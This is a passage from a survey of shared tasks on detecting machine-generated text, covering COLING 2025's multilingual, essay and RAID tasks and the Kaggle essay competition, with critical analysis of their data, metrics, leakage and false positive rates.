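- If the language was in the training data, the fine-tuned E5-large model classifies the text.
- For any other language, three small language models supply the same token probabilities and entropy that Genaios, SemEval's English winner, took from Llama 2. A small transformer processes these values and averages them over the text. A linear classifier combines the results with a representation of the text's meaning from XLM-R.

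Park and colleagues added the representation of meaning because it raised their F1 from 71.1% to 73.7%, although they could only guess why it helped. They also trained both routes on English alone. On the dev-test languages absent from the competition's training data, the second route then reached an F1 of 91.8%, compared with 90.3% for E5-large.

This small advantage did not carry over to the final test. Spanish and Dutch were not in the training data, so the second route should have handled them, but Nota AI's accuracy was 47.1% in Spanish and 68.9% in Dutch. The baseline, which did not treat new languages differently, scored 90.5% and 92.5%. Nota AI did better than the baseline in Kazakh and Hebrew but much worse in Japanese and Vietnamese.

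### Were unseen languages harder?

Wang and colleagues conclude that scores dropped significantly on unseen languages. They count six such languages in the test set, shown in the last six rows below.

| Language | Human / machine texts in training | Test texts | Grape | Nota AI | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19,315 / 15,969 | 63,009 | 94.2% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Urdu | 2,085 / 1,676 | 30,505 | 68.7% | 67.2% | 68.4% |
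| Russian | 684 / 630 | 27,158 | 67.1% | 58.9% | 55.3% |
| Arabic | 344 / 1,770 | 10,670 | 71.2% | 66.8% | 68.4% |
| Italian | 0 / 4,174 | 5,296 | 52.9% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| German | 231 / 4,462 | 1,865 | 88.3% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Indonesian | 1,895 / 2,081 | 1,200 | 89.6% | 87.4% | 68.2% |
| Dutch | Dev-test only | 1,200 | 82.2% | 68.9% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | Dev-test only | 1,200 | 89.5% | 47.1% | 90.5% |
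| Kazakh | None | 2,471 | 55.5% | 92.5% | 82.8% |
| Vietnamese | None | 2,326 | 90.5% | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Norwegian | None | 1,544 | 80.3% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Hindi | None | 1,199 | 51.8% | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Hebrew | None | 1,182 | 86.7% | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Japanese | None | 600 | 77.0% | 72.2% | 90.0% |

The organisers support their conclusion mainly with Grape's scores, such as its 51.8% in Hindi. They also list Russian among the best languages, at 89.6%, but that figure is for Indonesian. An average that weights each language equally shows how unusual Grape was.

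| System | Six unseen | Other nine | Eight absent from training | Seven in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape, first | 73.6% | 78.2% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| rockstart, second | 84.2% | 73.8% | 85.9% | 68.9% |
| Nota AI, third | 79.8% | 69.8% | 74.3% | 73.2% |
| LuxVeri, fourth | 85.0% | 73.5% | 86.6% | 68.4% |
| TechExperts, fifth | 80.2% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 69.4% |
| Baseline | 81.4% | 74.3% | 83.9% | 69.4% |

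Among the top five teams, only Grape did worse on the six unseen languages than on the other nine. That gap disappears if Spanish and Dutch, which appeared only in the dev-test set, also count as unseen.

The languages also differed in the kinds of text they included, so the results don't show that unseen languages are easier. The unseen ones contained a large share of Wikipedia articles, while Urdu and Italian had only news. A language could also count as seen with very little training data, as Russian did with 1,314 of the 674,083 training texts.

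Class balance was another problem. The training data had no human-written Italian texts, so a model could learn to label all Italian as machine-generated. In the test set, 2,800 of the 5,296 Italian texts (52.9%) are machine-generated. Eighteen of the 25 ranked teams and the baseline scored 52.9% on Italian, and two more teams scored 52.8%. They evidently gave the same answer for every Italian text, or almost every one, and so labelled practically all the human-written texts as machine-generated. *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* offers a partial remedy. Its 2025 experiments lowered false positive rates by balancing human and machine training texts and adding altered ones. Teams in this task had no human-written Italian texts to add, because the rules excluded outside data.

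German, Norwegian and Hebrew appear to have the opposite flaw, with no machine texts in their test sets. The number of test texts in each language equals the number of human texts the organisers had collected. The 19th-placed system also had an accuracy of 4.2% in German and 0.0% in Hebrew, which is almost impossible on a balanced test but would be expected if all the texts were human and the system flagged nearly all of them as machine-generated. If so, the accuracies in these languages measure only false positives. Grape flagged 13% of the Hebrew texts and 20% of the Norwegian ones, but these results don't show how much machine text it would have caught.

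The overall ranking is a weak measure of performance on new languages, because Chinese makes up 42% of the test set and the six unseen languages together make up 6%. Grape's advantage over the baseline in Chinese and Russian was large enough to account for its whole lead.

### News, essays and other genres

| Genre | Test texts | Grape | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 57,590 | 65.1% | 61.6% |
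| Wikipedia | 11,687 | 80.2% | 85.2% |
| Questions and answers | 24,854 | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| Summaries | 13,600 | 70.0% | 58.6% |
| Essays | 2,201 | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| Government reports | 19,736 | 87.0% | 76.2% |
| Tweets | 1,325 | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Other, including poetry | 4,214 | 84.2% | 83.2% |

Wang and colleagues treat the first four genres as familiar from training and the last four as new. They write that systems did better on the familiar genres, but the accuracies show the reverse. Weighted by the number of texts, Grape's average accuracy was 75% on the familiar genres and 88% on the new ones, while the baseline's was 71% and 80%.

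Language probably explains much of this. The essays, the questions and answers and the government reports are all in Chinese, by far the best represented test language in training. The 99.3% on essays therefore shows that Grape recognised essays by Chinese high school students, but not how it would do on essays in other languages. About 86% of the government reports the organisers collected were machine-generated, so always answering "machine" would have scored about as well as Grape on them.

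The tweets, all in Arabic, probably all have the same label. Accuracy on them ranges from 0.1% to 100%, and a system that gave every tweet the same answer would score at or near one of those extremes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two teams with perfect scores may have used approaches suited to tweets, but if the tweets do share one label, a system that always answered with that label would also have scored 100%.

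News was the largest genre and the one where the leading systems did worst. Urdu and Italian supplied 62% of it, and the constant answers in Italian lowered the score. But Grape did no better on news in the other languages, where its accuracy was about 63%. No team exceeded 65.1% on news overall. That is too inaccurate for a publisher to rely on, especially since many of the errors were human articles flagged as machine-generated.

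People did much better on some of the same sources. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 native speakers with experience of language models to identify human texts in nine languages, and their average accuracy was 87.6%. Most systems gave one constant answer on the Italian news, but a postdoctoral researcher shown 300 pairs from the same source identified the human article in 99.7% of them. Accuracy was 100% on Russian news and 85.2% on Hindi news.

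The comparison favours the people, who usually saw a human text and a machine text side by side and in some languages had studied labelled examples. The detectors had to judge each text alone. When people judged single texts, they were right 80% of the time on Russian summaries and 50% on Arabic tweets. Still, the results show that the machine-written news contained clues that the detectors failed to use. According to Wang, Xing and colleagues, human texts had more concrete names, numbers and places, reflected local culture better, and varied more in length and structure. People found Wikipedia articles harder, with 51% accuracy in Vietnamese, probably because language models were trained on so much of Wikipedia.

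The organisers also used such observations to write prompts for more human-like text, which most of the leading teams' systems detected less well.

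## Student essays: the Kaggle competition and the Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge

Essays made up a third of the English test in COLING's multilingual task, and two other competitions used only essays. "LLM - Detect AI Generated Text" ran on Kaggle until 22 January 2024 and used essays by school students. The Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge, a separate task at COLING 2025, used essays in English and Arabic, many of them by language learners.

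### Kaggle: three generated essays to learn from

The Kaggle competition was by far the largest on detecting machine-generated text. Chamezopoulos, Herrmannova and colleagues (2024) count more than 5,000 participants in 4,300 teams, with over 110,000 submissions, in *Overview of the DagPap24 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers*. The essays responded to seven prompts, including "Exploring Venus" and "Does the electoral college work?". The organisers used two of the prompts for the training file and kept the other five for a hidden test set of more than 9,000 essays. They did not tell teams which generators had produced the machine-written essays in the test set.

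Only three of the 1,378 training essays were machine-generated, so teams had to find or generate their own examples. Many shared what they made:

- thedrcat (2023), in *DAIGT Proper Train Dataset*, combined the official essays with texts from ChatGPT, Llama 70B and Falcon 180B, and with PERSUADE, a public corpus of student essays.
- alejopaullier, in *DAIGT External Dataset*, reused 2,421 machine texts from an earlier Kaggle competition.
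- carlmcbrideellis, in *LLM: Mistral-7B Instruct Texts*, generated 4,900 essays with one small open model, and added a version with 15% corruption to imitate the hidden test. Some participants suspected that the organisers had altered the test essays.

PERSUADE largely defeated the purpose of holding out five questions, because teams could train on thousands of real student answers to them. The Learning Agency's *Competition Data* describes it as a corpus of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by US middle and high school students on 15 questions. Participants worked out which seven of these the competition used. A second collection by the same user, carlmcbrideellis's *LLM: 7 Prompt Training Dataset*, has 14,247 human and 3,004 machine texts on those seven alone.

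Teams could also put the same questions to a language model. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), a model given the same PERSUADE task several times wrote highly similar essays. A team that guessed the question and the generator might therefore have produced essays very close to those in the test. Chamezopoulos and colleagues write that many competitors focused on reverse-engineering the prompts behind the test set, and that this may limit how far their findings apply elsewhere.

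Text length was also a clue to authorship in the shared data, as it was in DAGPap22. *Adaptive Ensembles of Fine-Tuned Transformers for LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2024) used a DAIGT collection of 44,206 texts in which the human texts were on average about a quarter longer than the machine-generated ones.

### What the leading Kaggle systems relied on

The winning team trained its own generators to write like students. Its code, copied in nhyha's *llm-detect-ai*, fine-tunes language models ranging from GPT-2 to a 13-billion-parameter Llama to predict the next word of real student essays from PERSUADE. Their output should therefore resemble student writing more than an ordinary chatbot's would, so a detector trained on it can't rely on polished prose alone to identify machine-generated essays.

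The team then trained three kinds of model:

- Large language models, fine-tuned with LoRA to classify essays.
- A DeBERTa v3 with a ranking loss, which rewards the model for putting machine essays above human ones. This suited the competition, which scored entries by ROC-AUC.
- An embedding model, which turns each essay into a row of numbers so that the program can find the most similar essays for each one in the test.

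Several other high-placed entries learned from the test set. Kaggle ran each team's code on the hidden essays, and the code could read all of them before labelling any, which PAN's 2026 rules forbid.

The 21st-place program made full use of this access. It estimated which question each test essay answered, then kept only the DAIGT essays on the five most common questions. It corrected spelling in the training and test essays and learned from the test essays how to split text into pieces. A linear model then classified essays by how often short sequences of these pieces appeared in them.

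The next step was pseudo-labelling, in which a program treats its own most confident answers as if they were correct. The program added the 1,000 test essays that looked most machine-like and the 1,000 that looked most human to the training data with those labels, then trained again. It repeated this several times with more essays each time. Another medal-winning team called pseudo-labelling the "secret sauce" of many top solutions and regretted not pursuing it.

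The 12th-placed entrant combined two detectors. One was a DeBERTa model trained on 820,000 texts, half of them passages from the web and half continuations by language models, mostly versions of Mistral and Llama 2. The entrant cut both kinds of text to similar lengths so that the model could not learn to tell them apart by length. The other detector counted only word sequences that occurred in the test essays, which the entrant acknowledged amounted to leaking information from the test. In the final average, the counting detector had a weight of 85% and DeBERTa 15%.

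Most of these techniques would be of little use to a teacher with one essay to check. An examination board with thousands of answers to the same question could use them, but pseudo-labelling would be risky. The 21st-placed program always labelled the 1,000 most suspicious essays as machine-generated and then trained on those labels, so it would have learned to flag writing like theirs even if no student had used a language model.

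The sixth-placed entry depended far less on the test data. It used Phi-2, a small language model, to compute a few features based on entropy. A one-class support vector machine drew a boundary around the human essays in the official training file and flagged anything outside it as suspect. The entrant used other participants' machine-generated essays only to choose the features. Such a detector needs no examples from a new generator, but it may flag people who write differently from the students in the file. The competition didn't test this, because its human essays all came from similar students.

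### From the public to the private leaderboard

During a Kaggle competition, the public leaderboard shows teams' scores on one part of the test set. The final ranking is based on the private leaderboard, which uses the other part. Teams made about 26 submissions on average, so they had plenty of opportunity to tune their systems to the public part.

CLIST's *Standings LLM* (2024) lists the changes for a small group of entrants. The entrant who finished eighth climbed 1,023 places, although their score fell by 0.006, to 0.96. The scores of those who finished 130th, 757th and 2,819th fell much more, by 0.059, 0.068 and 0.123.

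The history of the 21st-placed entry shows how the public scores misled teams about which version to choose.

| Version | Public ROC-AUC | Private ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence counts and linear models | 0.972–0.977 | About 0.894–0.905 |
| With pseudo-labelling | 0.983 | 0.922 |
| With 50 mid-ranked essays scored again | 0.984 | 0.929 |
| Combined with DistilRoBERTa, a small transformer | 0.982 | 0.957 |
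| Version the entrant chose | 0.986 | 0.932 |

The entrant did not choose the version that scored best on the private leaderboard, because it had scored 0.002 worse than the previous version on the public leaderboard. The team that regretted neglecting pseudo-labelling made the same mistake with one of its systems.

Pseudo-labelling raised the private score by about two points, so it did more than fit the public essays. But the test set also included the private essays, and the program had trained on some of them, so neither leaderboard measured how well it would do on essays that were unavailable during training.

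Model size alone did not help. The 12th-placed entrant fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a sample of the web data and scored only 0.642 on the public leaderboard, and the medal-winning team also got poor results from Mistral. The winners used fine-tuned language models too, but their training data included essays in the style of students. Training data probably mattered more than model size, although no entry tested the two separately.

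Because ROC-AUC requires no threshold, the results also leave out the false positive rate, which a school would most need to know.

### The Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge

Teams in the COLING challenge had far more machine-generated text to train on. *GenAI Content Detection Task 2* (Chowdhury, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2025) lists seven generators: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. *IntegrityAI at GenAI Detection Task 2* (AL-Smadi, 2025) gives the number of essays in each set.

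| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of human essays for training | 12,100 TOEFL essays; 1,200 IELTS essays | 1,197 by native and non-native writers; 195 by native undergraduates; 270 by learners and heritage speakers |
| Training set, machine / human | 1,467 / 629 | 925 / 1,145 |
| Validation set, machine / human | 391 / 1,235 | 299 / 182 |
| Evaluation set for the development phase | 869 | 886 |
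| Final test set | 1,130 | 293 |
| Teams in the final ranking | 25 | 21 |

The first row lists what was available to the organisers, who used only a fraction of the English essays. Arabic essays were much harder to collect, because many exist only on paper and software for reading scanned Arabic is unreliable. Some online archives also had broken links or incorrect information about the writers.

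Fifty-six teams registered. They submitted answers for the evaluation set during development, then had four days to label the final test set. The official measure was macro-F1, and only a team's latest submission counted. Seven teams described their systems in papers.

The baseline was a support vector machine using TF-IDF-weighted counts of single words. It scored 47.8% in English and 46.1% in Arabic, below the 50% that random guessing would achieve on a balanced test. CMI-AIGCX won in English with 99.9%, using token-level features from Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning it. IntegrityAI, AL-Smadi's entry, won in Arabic with 98.4%.

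IntegrityAI is based on AraELECTRA, an Arabic version of the language model ELECTRA, which was first trained to identify which words in a sentence another model had replaced. AL-Smadi fine-tuned AraELECTRA on the challenge's essays and combined its output with seven simple measures of style: the number of words, sentences, commas and full stops, the average length of words and of sentences, and the variety of the vocabulary.

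Without the style measures, the Arabic score fell from 98.4% to 96.9%. AL-Smadi concludes that the measures help the system generalise, but the difference amounts to only about four of the 293 essays. Several of the measures also depend directly on essay length, and AL-Smadi did not test them one at a time. If the human and machine essays differed in length, some of the benefit could come from length alone.

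The English results are less clear. AL-Smadi reports second place with an F1 of 99.7% from a larger ELECTRA model, and 98.5% from a small one, but the official results list the team 15th, with 87.3%. If the official score belongs to the version that AL-Smadi submitted, that version fell about 13 points from its 100% on the evaluation set, and the two higher figures come from later runs.

### How different the test was from the training data

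Kaggle's organisers reserved five questions for the test, but teams could find student answers to them in the PERSUADE collection. Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this problem by building a new collection, GRACE, for the final test of the Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge.

| | Kaggle | Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine essays in the official training set | 3 | 1,467 in English; 925 in Arabic |
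| New material in the test | Five questions; generators unknown to the teams | New writers and questions; machine paraphrases |
| Access to test essays | Code could train on them | Teams had them for four days, without labels |
| Measure | ROC-AUC | Macro-F1 |

For GRACE, the organisers recruited people to write essays of five types, with several questions for each type. For English, they added coursework by university students, after removing names and other personal information by hand. Models generated the machine essays either by writing from scratch or by paraphrasing human-written essays. The instructions to the models also differed from those used for the training data.

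The best detectors therefore generalised to some extent beyond their training data. The human essays in the English training data came from language examinations. A detector that had only learned to recognise examination answers or learners' mistakes should have done badly on university coursework, but the winner made almost no errors on it.

How well the detectors would handle new generators is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues list the seven models used for the training data but name none for the test data. If the same models were used for both, the results don't measure performance on unfamiliar ones. The organisers also don't give separate scores for paraphrases and essays generated from scratch. Scores on the paraphrases would have been more informative, because these essays keep a person's ideas and structure and only the wording is machine-generated.

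The baseline's low score doesn't prove that the test was hard. In English, the baseline scored even lower during development, with 29.8% on essays where IntegrityAI scored 100%. Word counts were a respectable baseline in most of the earlier competitions, so the problem here was probably how the baseline was trained. Machine essays made up 70% of the English training set but only 24% of the validation set. As at DAGPap22, such an imbalance can lead a simple classifier to flag too many human texts. The gap between the baseline and the winners is therefore a poor measure of how much the winners had learned.

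In *RA at GenAI Detection Task 2*, participants Gharib and Elgendy (2025) reported scores of 96.9% in English and 95.7% in Arabic, both above average, but argued that current benchmarks do not accurately reflect real-world use.

### Native and non-native writers

Neither competition appears to have published results by the writers' language background. The organisers of the COLING challenge had much of the information needed for this. Their records for the English training essays include the writer's country, level of study, proficiency and examination score. The Arabic sources include one collection written entirely by native speakers and another written entirely by learners and heritage speakers, who grew up with Arabic at home but usually live in a country where another language dominates. Separate false positive rates for those two collections would have been a useful start, though they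 would have covered only the development data.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the human authors in the final test as recruited participants and university students, but don't give their first languages. Macro-F1 also doesn't show how many of the errors were on essays by language learners. An Arabic score of 98.4% means about five errors in 293 essays, and anywhere from none to all of those could be on learners' essays.

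The two competitions' systems may make different errors because their human training essays came from different groups. Kaggle's came mainly from school students in the United States, while those in the English half of the COLING challenge came from people taking tests of English as a foreign language. The English COLING detectors should therefore be less likely to flag a learner's essay than the baseline in COLING's multilingual task, which flagged more than half of the human IELTS essays. However, a detector whose human examples all came from learners may treat fluent, error-free English as a sign of machine authorship. The winner's near-perfect score suggests that it avoided this on GRACE, but the 25 English systems may have differed widely.

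### Later tests on other essays

No published study appears to have tested either competition's winning systems on a separate collection of essays. Later researchers have mostly reused the data and trained new detectors. *Adaptive Ensembles of Fine-Tuned Transformers for LLM-Generated Text Detection* used DAIGT for training and took its second test set from a collection with different topics and text lengths. *AI Generated Text Detection* (Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues, 2026) combined DAIGT with HC3 and split the texts by topic, so that a detector could not benefit from having seen other answers to the same question, an advantage that Kaggle's participants had sought.

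The dataset in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* would be particularly good for testing the winning Kaggle systems. It uses tasks from PERSUADE and two other corpora, and has 5,460 essays each from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, both newer than the competition. The model's contribution to the essays varies across several levels, and at two of them a second program rewrites the model's essay. Running the winning systems on this data would show how well they detect rewritten text and text from newer models when the questions are familiar.

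## The RAID task at COLING 2025: testing on known generators and text types

In the third detection task at COLING 2025, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*) tested whether a single detector can recognise text from many generators and domains if it has trained on all of them. They argue that this matters in practice because most text sent to a commercial detector probably comes from a few popular models and a few kinds of writing. Teams knew every generator and domain in advance, and the organisers held out only individual articles. The data came from RAID, a benchmark that several of the same researchers had released in 2024.

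### What RAID contains

RAID starts from 14,971 human-written English texts in eight domains: BBC news, arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia introductions, book summaries, Reddit posts, movie reviews, poems and recipes. Eleven generators received the title of each text in a fixed prompt and wrote a counterpart. The generators were GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, the chat version of Llama 2 70B, and the plain and chat versions of Mistral 7B, MPT 30B and Cohere's command model.

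Dugan and colleagues took abstracts only from papers dated 2023 or later, so that the generators could not have memorised them. ChatGPT was already available by then, so some of the abstracts labelled human may be partly machine-written.

RAID also varies the decoding strategy, the rule by which a generator picks each token from its probabilities. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, while under random sampling it draws one according to the probabilities. The six open models also wrote texts both ways with a repetition penalty, which changes the probability of token $i$ to

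$$p_i=\frac{\exp\left(x_i/(T\theta_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(x_j/(T\theta_j)\right)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score for the token, $T$ is the temperature, and $\theta_i$ is 1.2 if the token has already appeared in the text and 1 otherwise. Dividing a positive score by 1.2 makes the token less likely, which reduces repetition. When Dugan and colleagues tested existing detectors, the penalty lowered detection rates by up to 38 points. Binoculars detected every news article that GPT-4 generated with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral generated with random sampling and the penalty.

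Each human text has 34 machine counterparts, four from each open model and two from each of the others. RAID also includes texts altered in 11 ways, from changes in spelling and spacing to automatic rewording, bringing the total to about 6.3 million texts. The task did not use a separate release, described in *raid bench*, that adds Python code and news in German and Czech.

The hidden test set had 200 human texts per domain and all their machine counterparts, for a total of 1,600 human and 54,400 machine texts before alterations. One track used only the unaltered texts, and the other also included the altered ones.

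### A separate threshold for each domain

With 34 machine texts for every human one, a detector that labelled everything as machine-generated would be 97% accurate. The organisers therefore ranked systems by their detection rate at a false positive rate of 5%, as in the original RAID study.

They set a separate threshold for each detector in each domain. Their program started at the average score of the domain's human texts and moved the threshold in steps until the detector flagged 5% of those texts. Whenever it overshot that target, it halved the step and reversed direction.

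The thresholds Dugan and colleagues found for three older detectors show how much this procedure can matter. RADAR is a detector trained in competition with a paraphrasing model, and Originality is a commercial product.

| Detector | News | Abstracts | Movie reviews | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.022 | 0.310 | 0.997 | 0.016 |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.371 | 0.998 |
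| Originality | 0.375 | 0.257 | 0.461 | 0.750 |

A text with a RADAR score of 0.5 would count as machine-generated if it were a news article and as human if it were a movie review. To use such thresholds, a person must know what kind of text they are checking and have a set of similar texts known to be written by people. A journal that screens only abstracts could do this, but a website that receives all kinds of writing would struggle. The task overview does not give the winners' thresholds, so it is unclear how well the winners would do with a single threshold for every domain.

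The organisers also tuned the thresholds on the human texts in the test set, which no user could do. A 5% false positive rate on 200 texts is only ten texts, so the rate on new human texts from the same source could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

### Detection rates

Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The table gives the detection rate of each team's best entry in each track.

| Team or baseline | Unaltered texts | With altered texts |
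|---|---|---|
| Leidos | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| USTC-BUPT | 98.1% | 92.7% |
| ALERT | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| CNLP-NITS-PP | 90.5% | 41.6% |
| LuxVeri | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Baseline: Binoculars | 79.0% | 71.3% |
| MOSAIC | 75.2% | 69.4% |
| 1-800-SHARED-TASKS | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| Random | 3.2% | 6.5% |

The best earlier results on RAID were 94.9% and 86.2%, and Dugan and colleagues say in their conference slides that they had not expected anyone to exceed 99%. Leidos, a technology company, entered four versions of its system and Pangram entered one, so a lead of 0.1 points is no evidence that Leidos had the better method. CNLP-NITS-PP's steep drop is also misleading because the two scores come from different systems. Its best system on the altered texts caught only 46.7% of the unaltered ones.

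The winning system caught 99.9% of the machine-generated texts in both news and abstracts. The average detection rate across all entries and baselines was lowest for poetry (58.1%) and highest for recipes (78.5%) and abstracts (74.6%), possibly because recipes and abstracts follow fixed formulas.

The other baselines were RADAR (65.6%), GLTR (59.7%) and a RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text (55.7%). The organisers did not run commercial detectors for the task, but they had tested four on RAID in January 2024. On unaltered texts, Originality caught 85.0%, Winston 71.0% and GPTZero 66.5%. ZeroGPT caught 65.5%, but its false positive rate could not be lowered to 5%, and it flagged about half of the human-written recipes.

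It is hard to tell from these comparisons which methods are best, because the leading teams had trained on RAID and the developers of the older detectors had not. The two teams known to have entered systems not trained on RAID, MOSAIC and 1-800-SHARED-TASKS, both finished below Binoculars. Even a single detector's accuracy depended heavily on its familiarity with the generator. GPTZero caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts but only 24.8% of those by the plain version of MPT.

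### How the leading teams trained their systems

Leidos fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa. To stop the surplus of machine texts from dominating the training, it weighted errors on each class by

$$w_i=\frac{N}{C\,n_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of training texts, $C$ the number of classes and $n_i$ the number of texts in class $i$. With two classes and 34 machine texts per human one, an error on a human text counts 34 times as much as an error on a machine text. Leidos also tried versions without weights and versions with more than two classes. All four caught at least 99.1% of the unaltered machine texts, so the weights were not essential to the result. They helped more on altered texts, where they raised the two-class version from 95.7% to 97.2%.

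Pangram, which sells a detector, used LoRA to fine-tune a much larger model, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, on its own large collection of texts. It then ran this detector on the RAID training set and picked out the 50,000 texts with the largest errors. It added the machine-generated texts among them, along with their human counterparts, to the training data and trained the detector again.

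USTC-BUPT used RoBERTa-large with focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples the model already classifies easily. The team also cut the number of machine texts to two for every human text. Its second entry, a smaller RoBERTa fine-tuned on part of the RAID data, detected only 30.8% of the machine texts overall, with rates from 3.1% on reviews to 98.8% on recipes. Training on RAID data was therefore not enough to ensure reliable detection across text types.

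Dugan and colleagues note that three of the top four teams, though not the winner, concentrated on difficult examples in some way. They acknowledge that the competition can't isolate the effect of any one technique.

### Altered texts

Teams could train on as many altered texts as they liked because they had the organisers' code for producing the alterations. Several teams also cleaned up unusual characters and spacing before classifying a text, which undid many of the simpler changes. Rewording was harder to counter because no clean-up can restore the original words. Even so, the leading entries from Leidos and Pangram caught about 92% of the machine texts under the alterations that lowered their detection rates most.

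Some alterations seemed to make detection easier. Binoculars scored 79% on unaltered texts and 99% on one kind of altered text. This is probably because the organisers judged altered machine texts by thresholds set on unaltered human texts. A detector that flags anything unusual about the characters will do very well on such a test, but it would also flag human text with the same peculiarity.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests this explanation by altering RAID's human texts as well. Of 99 combinations of detector and alteration, 22 appeared to improve detection when only the machine texts were altered, but none did when both kinds of text were. Detectors set to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts flagged up to 98% of altered ones. The task's scores on altered texts therefore measure how much machine text a detector catches, but the 5% false positive rate does not apply to human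 texts with similar changes.

### What 99% detection means

In the overview, Dugan and colleagues conclude that detectors can be accurate across a large but fixed set of generators and domains, but they do not extend this conclusion to unseen models. In most domains in the original RAID study, a detector trained on GPT-2 text caught more than 95% of GPT-2's output but rarely more than 60% of other models' text. The baselines' accuracy fell sharply in the workshop's multilingual task, which took its test texts from new collections.

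The organisers also consider a less favourable explanation, that the detectors learned peculiarities of RAID. They found that the machine-generated recipes had numbered steps, while the human ones did not. Human abstracts contained regular line breaks that machine ones lacked. Some chat models opened with an offer to help, and some of the older models repeated themselves. In their slides, the organisers answer "Maybe?" to both of their research questions, one on known sources and the other on known alterations.

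To measure the effect, the organisers removed the most obvious clues by hand and trained a RoBERTa-base model on the original and the cleaned data. Its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. This small drop suggests that the model did not depend mainly on the removed clues, but it is only a minimum estimate of the influence of such clues, because subtler ones remained. The organisers did not repeat the experiment with the winning systems.

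Length may have remained a clue to whether a text was machine-generated. Human texts in RAID averaged 379 tokens, compared with 186 for GPT-3 and 219 for the chat version of MPT, because the prompts, by design, did not specify a length. The organisers recommend that future tasks equalise length across all sources.

Dugan and colleagues also raise the possibility that some detectors had been trained on the test's human texts. Teams had links to the public collections these texts came from, so that they could gather more human writing for training. A detector trained on the test texts would give them unusually low scores, which would lower the threshold and cause more machine texts to exceed it. They think this is unlikely to have mattered because the test texts are a tiny fraction of most of the collections. The argument is weaker for movie reviews, where RAID's creators had used all 1,143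 available texts.

Even a clean version of RAID would cover only one prompt per domain for each type of model. Dugan and colleagues do not know whether the results extend to users who vary their instructions or ask for text that detectors will miss. They recommend testing many prompts and paraphrasing tools, with stricter limits on false positives. Stricter limits would require more human texts, because one false positive among the 200 in a domain is already a rate of 0.5%.

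### Later tests of Pangram and another high-ranking detector

Researchers still use RAID's hidden test set, for example in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), although the generators in the set all date from 2023 or earlier. Tests on other data have mostly involved Pangram's commercial product, whose later versions differ from its competition entry.

One exception is an open detector from Desklib, a DeBERTa v3 model that ranked fifth on RAID's public leaderboard. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) tested it on another collection, where it caught 96.2% of the machine texts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on human and machine texts, was 87.2%, which means that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the human texts. Its ROC-AUC was 0.974, so a better threshold would have prevented many of these errors. The RAID task adjusts the threshold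 for every detector in every domain.

Pangram's product has had far fewer false alarms. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) and two of 20,100 older web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a very low false positive rate on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release if only the label "AI" counts as a positive, but a much higher rate if "mixed" also counts.

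For news, the available evidence is a comparison of two detectors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged and 500 that it had not. GPTZero classified 108 of the flagged articles as human-written and flagged ten of the others. Because we don't know who wrote the articles, we can't tell which detector was right.

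How much machine text Pangram misses depends strongly on the generator. In May 2026, *Synthetic Sources?* found that Pangram caught every text from three recent models. But in the study of scientific abstracts, the share of machine-rewritten abstracts it missed varied widely between model versions. In October 2026, *SnapJudge* tested Pangram on passages of mathematical scientific text by the then newly released GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram labelled at most a quarter of the passages as machine-generated or mixed.

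The detectors developed for *SnapJudge* also did worse on the two new models. Their developers then added 269 passages by GPT-6 and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of the training data, and detection clearly improved. Developers can thus adapt a detector to an unfamiliar generator with a fairly small amount of new training data, but they have to add more whenever a sufficiently different model appears.

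## News articles: M-DAIGT, AraGenEval, AbjadGenEval and ALTA

No team in COLING's multilingual task labelled more than 65.1% of the news articles correctly. Several smaller competitions, most of them on news, produced far higher scores. They ran between 2023 and 2026 in English, Arabic and Urdu, and the winner of one made no errors.

### M-DAIGT: perfect scores on CNN articles and arXiv abstracts

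M-DAIGT took place at RANLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and had one subtask on news and one on academic writing. Lamsiyah, Ezzini and colleagues (*M-DAIGT*, 2025) collected 7,000 articles from CNN's website and 7,000 arXiv abstracts from papers published before 2019. They give no dates for the CNN articles.

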